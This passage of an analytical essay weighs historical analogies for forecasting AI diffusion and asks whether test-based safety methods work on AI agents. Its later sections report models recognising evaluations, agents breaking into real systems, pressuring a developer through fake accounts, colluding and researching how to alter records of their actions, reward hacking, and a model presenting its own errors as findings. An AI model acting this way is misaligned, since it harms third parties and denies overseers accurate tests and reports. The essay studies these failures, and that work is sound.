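Much of the comparison between AI and older software is redundant in this way. The encryption program PGP spread quickly because people could copy the file, and they can copy a model's weights too. But someone who wants to know how fast the weights could spread needs only the size of the file and the speed of the connection. Similarly, the scarcity of advanced chips depends on the few firms and factories that make them, regardless of how scarce uranium is. People may have thought to ask these questions because of history, but the history adds little once they have the answers.

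### When there is no law to check

Slow diffusion is harder to check directly. Galileo could rely on a law of optics, but economists have no comparable theory for calculating how many years a new technology will take to raise productivity. The theory of complements explains why there should be a delay, but economists have to learn its length from experience. Even the belief that organisations change slowly comes from watching factories, hospitals and offices, so setting those cases aside removes much of the evidence that diffusion is usually slow.

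Davies and Russell show how a source can be indispensable. Suppose Bob and John own cars of the same make, model, engine, year and condition. A buyer may know that these features settle a car's value without knowing what the value is. If John's car is worth $3,500, the buyer can infer that Bob's is too, which Bob's car alone would not have revealed. (The buyer cannot infer that Bob's car is red because John's is.) Davies and Russell call this a determination rule:

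if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y),

where F stands for the features and G for whatever they settle.

Forecasting AI's delay from electricity's requires a rule of this kind in which G is the delay. F cannot just be "is a general-purpose technology", because electricity, personal computers and the internet all fit that description, yet Fink and colleagues found that electricity took far longer than the other two to reach the average country. Adding features to F, such as the need for new infrastructure, might make the rule more accurate. But each added feature leaves fewer past technologies that match AI, and eventually none will.

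Forecasters can instead look for a range of outcomes. In reference class forecasting, a planner collects similar past projects and moves the estimate for the new one towards their average. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum in Israel, and his team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When he asked a colleague about similar teams, the colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The past cases gave a much better forecast than the team's own plans, and using them required no theory of curriculum writing.

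*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends using historical cases as evidence for policy on similar grounds. It cites cases in which the oil and tobacco industries misrepresented important data, but denies that AI must develop in the same way or that AI companies have the same motives.

### A handful of cases

Reference classes work best when they are large. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) forecasts Amazon's sales growth from 1,073 firms, chosen from 109,792 candidates. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted only 24 general-purpose technologies since people first domesticated plants. Perhaps three of them (steam, electricity and computers) have good enough records to show a delay in productivity gains.

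Suppose steam, electricity and computers all paid off slowly, and let p be the share of general-purpose technologies that do. The chance of getting three slow cases in a row is p³, which is still 5 percent when p is 0.37. By the usual statistical standard, three slow cases are therefore consistent with nearly two-thirds of such technologies paying off quickly. The three cases are also not independent, since early power stations ran on steam and computers run on electricity. If they amount to only two independent cases, p could be as low as about 0.22.

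The list of cases is also biased towards successes, because people usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through the economy. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected atomic power to transform industry too. A list that omits such disappointments may help a forecaster estimate how long a successful technology takes to pay off, but it will exaggerate the chance that a promising one succeeds. The list may also exaggerate the usual delay, since economists keep returning to electricity partly because its payoff came surprisingly late.

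With so few cases, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Suppose a company releases an agent in 2027 that can run a firm's accounts unattended, and someone asks whether it will have reached the average country by 2040. The lags that Fink and colleagues estimated support either a yes or a no, depending on the class chosen.

| Reference class | Lags in years | Average | Forecast arrival |
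|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity 49, personal computers 14, internet 6 | 23 | 2050 |
| Recent digital technologies | Personal computers 14, internet 6, 4G 2 | 7 | 2034 |

Both classes are defensible, and they share two of their three members. Replacing electricity with 4G brings the forecast forward by 16 years.

A good reason to prefer the second class is that the agent, unlike electricity, would not need a new network. But that is a claim about what causes the delay, so the forecaster is again checking facts about AI. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that choosing the right class takes "both art and science" and warns that the method can miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent. Some forecasters expect such an outcome from AI.

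People who reject historical comparisons but extrapolate from AI's recent progress face the same difficulty. They use earlier AI models as their reference class and assume that future models belong in it.

### Two curves through the same points

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a critique of long-term technology prediction by two political scientists, argues that disagreements about AI's future are often really disagreements about history. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities soon and remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it.

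The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis draw different conclusions from largely the same record. Modis supplied much of the data on long-term change that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil expects exponential growth to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while Modis thinks growth is midway through an S-curve and will level off.

Early data cannot easily separate the two. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. An S-curve that starts at 1, grows at almost the same rate and has a ceiling of 1,000 follows

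y = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ),

where t is the number of years. It reaches 31 after five years but only 506 after ten. With five years of slightly inaccurate data, a forecaster could not tell which curve was right.

Forecasters have made mistakes with both curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent, though he did not present this as a rigorous forecast. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92 percent.

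They identify three questions behind the debate: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They think none of these can be answered with scientific proof. That may be true, but evidence can still count for or against particular answers, as it did against Adams and Modis. An employer can also see what an AI system does without deciding whether it is truly intelligent.

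Fisher and Severini report a sceptical argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu that applies only to some tasks. He argues that where there is no good information about the right outcome, AI has to learn mostly from how people act, and so will not do better than people. This does not cover tasks with a clear result, such as the board game Go. Barak notes that AlphaGo started by predicting human moves, then surpassed human play by playing against itself. Fisher and Severini also warn that a prediction can help to bring itself about, because companies and governments that think transformative AI is inevitable have a strong reason to race to build it first.

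### What 43 works took from nuclear history

Hatz defends comparisons without claiming that the two cases must be closely alike. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She excluded any that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth or that made no recommendations about AI. The remaining 43 dealt with four problems: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

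Most of the criticism Hatz reports concerns differences between nuclear technology and AI, such as AI's many civilian uses and the difficulty of monitoring software. Her central finding is that researchers still benefit from the comparison. They borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI, and they find precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. After 1945, for example, American officials seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly to an international body.

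Other writers draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) infer that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

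Concepts and precedents can help people think of policies even if AI is very unlike the bomb. Deterrence theory, for instance, helps researchers ask what, if anything, would discourage sabotage of a data centre. A warning needs more support because it is a prediction. Boudreaux and colleagues' warning depends on the assumption that states generally resist agreements that keep them in second place. The Soviet Union's refusal of the Baruch Plan supports this assumption, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a large exception, since more than 180 countries joined it without the right to the weapons that five others kept. To apply the warning to AI, someone would need to know why the Soviet Union refused and those countries agreed, and which of them a rival in AI would resemble.

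According to Hatz, several of the studies she reviewed warn that the nuclear age is a single case, that nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise, and that the historical record may be biased. Her selection also favours the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, because researchers who thought it worthless had little reason to write a study of it. Her review therefore gives good support for using nuclear history to find ideas, but little for using it to make predictions. Testing its predictive value would require collecting forecasts based on it and checking how many came true.

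## Do people and institutions still set the pace?

The more AI agents can build the complements that AI needs, such as new workflows and staff training, the weaker the comparison with electricity becomes. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect people and institutions to set the pace. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects them to matter much less, especially inside the companies that develop AI.

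### The boldest adopters

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence of slow adoption comes from cautious institutions such as hospitals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to pay a supplier, connect the product to its records and train its doctors. A doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without waiting for any of that. In one study the essay cites, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

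These figures are good evidence that general chatbots get into hospitals faster than specialised tools, but weaker evidence that hospitals work differently as a result. A doctor who gets a quick second opinion from a chatbot may treat patients better, but appointments, staffing and the rules about who signs a prescription can stay the same. Similarly, factories first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts.

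The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face few of the usual barriers. Regulators mostly leave them alone, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use new models before anyone else. The group expects AI to speed up their research so much that they reach superintelligence fairly soon. They could then use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group concedes that industry will face more barriers where it needs robots and refitted factories.

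If the group is right about the laboratories, slow adoption in the average firm offers little reassurance. But fast adoption in a laboratory is poor evidence that the average firm will soon change, so claims about each need separate evidence.

### Many users, few hours

Kapoor and Narayanan had already warned that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in an hour with AI than without it.

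The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of AI's importance, because a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That is a fair point about powerful people's decisions, but a country's output depends on billions of ordinary working hours, and AI cannot raise that output much while people use it in only a small share of those hours.

By 2026 AI was common at work, but most employees still did not use it every day. Fortune reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, and that the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, reports that in the third quarter 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.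 In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37 percent of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

All of these figures have gaps. A firm can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI. Gallup's figures show how often people use it, but not for how long. McKinsey relies on companies' own estimates of the effect on their profits, which may miss gains that competition has passed on to customers or that the cost of reorganising still offsets, as in the productivity J-curve. The 2024 survey covered all adults while Gallup's covered employees, so the difference between 40 and 53 percent does not measure growth.

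In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, a scholar of technology describes this as the usual pattern, in which early adopters show what a tool can do, others try it, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. On this account, the pace of adoption depends on how quickly people learn. An AI system that taught its own users might speed that up, though people would still need time to find out whether they could rely on it. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks AI is in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion. But he also thinks it already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which makes up roughly half of the American economy.

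### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Unreliable output is one reason that heavy use of AI may bring little gain. Epoch AI measured reliability by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Graders checked the results against the requirements that employees have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

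Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the 65 percent figure does not mean AI had taken over that share of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor needs time and a good knowledge of the subject to catch a mistake like that.

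In November Epoch AI tested six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results. A model's benchmark scores are evidently a poor guide to how much of a job it can do.

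The test covers one small research organisation, and it measures whether a model can do a task alone rather than how much it helps a person. It also suggests that gains may come in jumps. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Someone has to check all of a model's work until it reliably meets the standard, after which most of the checking can stop. Large gains could therefore soon follow the weak ones so far, if many tasks are close to that point.

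### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on coding and drafting and 10 on deciding what to do and judging the results. Even if AI made the coding and drafting instant, the project would still take 10 hours. Speeding up only that work can therefore make the project at most ten times faster.

In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

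Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula shows how AI could transform a laboratory while hardly affecting the economy. If AI had made 3.5 percent of American work (the upper end of the survey's range) instant in 2024, all the work together would have gone only 1/0.965, or 1.036, times as fast. In a laboratory where AI can do nine-tenths of the work, most of the possible gain depends on the last tenth.

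### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most laboratories about its own use of AI. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, Claude's share was above 90 percent in September and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

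Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to make them.

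Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR, the research group that evaluates AI models, disagree. A comment on Kwa's note applies the bottleneck argument to the code itself. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project still needs as much time for other work. Then even if coding took no time, the number of projects and the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise would mean that researchers now write more code per project, that some of it is wasted, or that the other work has sped up too.

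Staff surveys do not settle how much AI speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating AI's effect on productivity.

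In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI leads. "Leads" means roughly that AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. If AI made that 26 percent instant and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, so the true effect could be much larger. An obvious weakness of the measure is that Claude itself rated how automated each kind of task was.

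The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying company data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

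METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and METR found that this had not caused the acceleration. Suppose better algorithms normally account for half of all progress. They must then arrive three times as fast for the total to double, since

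0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra first allows for four to nine times as much work, then raises her guess to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

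Other estimates of the speed-up that researchers would need vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about five times would be enough, and takes an earlier statement by Anthropic to imply about 40 times. The gap depends largely on how much experiments hold research back. Under Cotra's square-root rule, extra work always helps somewhat, whereas the bottleneck formula puts a ceiling on the benefit because it assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for too little of another.

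### Choosing the next experiment

In AI research, the last tenth probably includes deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same second model always wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked under these conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was used as the standard.

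They compared how much chip time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The models' main recent gain was in reaching good results with less chip time. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, whatever the chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

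That still matters for the bottleneck formula. If the last 10 hours of the 100-hour project are spent waiting for experiments, a model that needs 2.3 times less experimentation cuts them to about 4.3 hours. The maximum speedup for the whole project then rises from 10 times to about 23 times.

TasteVal's tasks provide a quick, exact score, which real research rarely does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment to check.

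None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. The tasks may not have required invention, so this result doesn't show that people are still needed for original ideas.

TasteVal also gave everyone the problem to solve, and models seem weaker at choosing problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would get 50 percent, and human researchers get an estimated 77 percent. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues,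 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. But *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both treat human choices as the right answer, so a model with better judgement than people would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

### Can AI do the last tenth?

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. It examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would do next. The best model of November 2025 chose better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another Claude model judged the answers, the improvement is more informative than either score.

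Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if people always had to set the direction. But under the bottleneck formula, if people keep 5 percent of the work and AI cannot speed up that part, research can go at most 20 times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but the speed-up would level off as it neared that limit.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, expects people to be left with only a small market for things that are valuable because a human made them. If AI does everything better than people, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI will also do any new jobs it creates. Both premises are disputed. Even if AI could do every job better, a law might still require a human judge or a doctor's signature.

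In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the comparison with earlier technologies could fail after a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but he denies that any lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that labs could make fast progress, and disagree mostly about how soon that progress would change the world outside.

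Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction will slow AI's self-improvement, using Amdahl's law as an analogy. A reader asked whether that friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. The answer probably depends on the kind of work. Models may learn to choose good experiments, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year can't be shortened unless regulators accept other evidence.

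Approval steps remain only while people require them. Anthropic expects human review of code to become a bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude, and a laboratory can respond by reviewing less. According to IT之家, the company's monitoring system already flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. Hospitals have much less freedom to drop their checks, so the last tenth of the work that still needs people may shrink quickly in AI research but hardly change in medicine.

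### Evidence that would decide between them

The bottleneck formula offers a way to test whether people still limit the pace of research in laboratories. Suppose models speed up nine-tenths of the work tenfold, and later a hundredfold. If people still do the last tenth at their old speed, overall research goes from 5.3 to 9.2 times its original pace, which is less than double. If research speeds up by much more than that, the last tenth must be shrinking too. To apply the test, outsiders would need figures on computing power, staffing and progress on open-ended work, and Anthropic withheld much of the data that METR found most useful. It would also help to know the share of research that AI does with full autonomy, especially if someone other than Claude rated how autonomous the work was.

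In the wider economy, the most useful measures would be how long established firms take to reorganise around a new agent and how much human work that requires. National productivity figures would be less useful because of the J-curve. If agents began to complete in a week reorganisations that used to take a team a year, and firms then changed how they worked, the main reason for comparing AI to electricity would no longer hold. But if firms still had to wait a year for their insurers, auditors and managers to agree, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right that institutions still set the pace.

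## Do safety methods for passive hazards work on systems that act?

Before a new bridge opens, engineers sometimes park loaded lorries on it and measure how far it bends. This is a good guide to how the bridge will carry ordinary traffic, because steel and concrete respond to a load the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting them. An AI agent may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because any signs that it is being tested are part of its input, and anything in its input can change what it does.

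### Three thousand clean trials

If a system passes all 3,000 of a developer's test tasks, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A system that failed one task in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 only about 5 percent of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because n trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A treatment that harmed none of its first 30 patients could still harm up to one in ten.

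The rule works only if the trials are independent, the test tasks resemble real ones and someone notices every failure. The system must also behave the same way in tests and in real use. Bridge engineers can assume this, and car regulators did too until 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on for them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

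Engineers deliberately wrote Volkswagen's software to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model could learn in training to change its behaviour in response to signs of a test, even if nobody intended it to. The model would not need to be conscious or mean to deceive anyone.

Let r be the share of tests that a system recognises, and suppose it never fails those. Let q be its failure rate on all other tasks, including every task in real use. Each test then reveals a failure with probability (1 − r)q, so 3,000 clean trials show only that

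q < 1 / (1,000 × (1 − r)).

| Share of tests recognised | Highest plausible failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| All | No limit |

If customers gave the system 10,000 tasks a day, a developer who ignored its ability to recognise tests would expect at most 10 failures a day. If the system recognised 99 percent of tests, there could be 1,000. Running 100 times as many tests would bring the limit back to 10, but the developer would have to know r, the fraction of tests the system recognises, to know how many to run. If the system recognises every test, running more tests would not lower the limit.

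### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and models had a good deal of it by 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

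There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. In their tests, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

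### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, and it later found a fourth incident. An outside company had built the tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

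Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It identified two faults in their behaviour: biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

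The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the evidence from that session piece by piece to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent of it as real. More signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change its actions. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably made it drop its original plan.

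Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. This is reassuring, but Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm in private. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the session to ask whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time. The figure was 27 percent when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

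The finding also doesn't cover a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer.

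A failure rate depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In the AISI test, the rate was about one in five. Most of the runs Anthropic reviewed presumably gave the model no opportunity comparable to the one in the AISI test, so the lower rate doesn't reliably predict what the model would do if it had one.

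CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one at Google in September. Bridge inspectors never have to allow for concealment by the structure they inspect, but concealment did come up in OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the test's automatic scorer to check how they had reached their answers.

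### When a model treats reality as a test

The incidents complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Anthropic ran several models in a simulated version of the security test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

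Treating a situation as a test seems to have made o3 behave better and the Claude models behave worse. These results are compatible because a model may follow rules more carefully when it expects to be graded, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may think the harm is fake too. Anthropic points out that much of its training takes place in simulations, which may incline models to assume they are in one when unsure.

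This means a test can mislead in either direction. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 30 percent of situations that it treats as fake and 0.1 percent of those it treats as real, and it mistakes 1 percent of real situations for fake ones. Its failure rate in real use is

0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004,

or one in 250. A test that the model always recognised would show a rate 75 times too high. A perfectly convincing test would show one in 1,000, four times too low, unless it also reproduced the model's occasional mistake about what is real.

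Improvements in a model's behavior are also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated, and either would produce the same test score.

### How often agents cheat

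Reward hacking, or cheating, is a milder kind of misbehaviour that is common enough to measure directly. It means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

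| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate of cheating is nearly 80 times the lowest, so how often AI agents cheat is not fixed. Developers can evidently reduce it, at least in tests, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, less than a third of Opus 5's rate.

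Small differences between the best models mean much less. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each version of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still cheat as often as 2.4 percent of the time. But five runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. If a model always made the same choice in a given scenario, the test would amount to only 25 independent trials, and the limit would be about 12 percent.

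Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. A detailed warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. A developer that tests a model only with such a warning therefore won't learn how often it cheats for customers who don't write one.

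The rule of three can also fail when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If 3,000 agents work in 30 teams whose members share results, a cautious analyst should count closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. That raises the upper limit on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in ten.

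Most agents also copied a cheat that was merely labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A record of the cheat made these agents more likely to cheat, whereas airlines circulate reports of near misses because pilots who read about a mistake are less likely to repeat it.

### Chance failures and opponents

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security. Safety means protecting against chance failures, such as those caused by a worn bolt or a gust of wind, while security means protecting against an opponent who looks for weaknesses and adapts to the defences.

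Three thousand random tests will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a billion. Ordinary users will almost certainly miss it too, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The rule of three therefore gives no upper bound on how often a program fails under attack.

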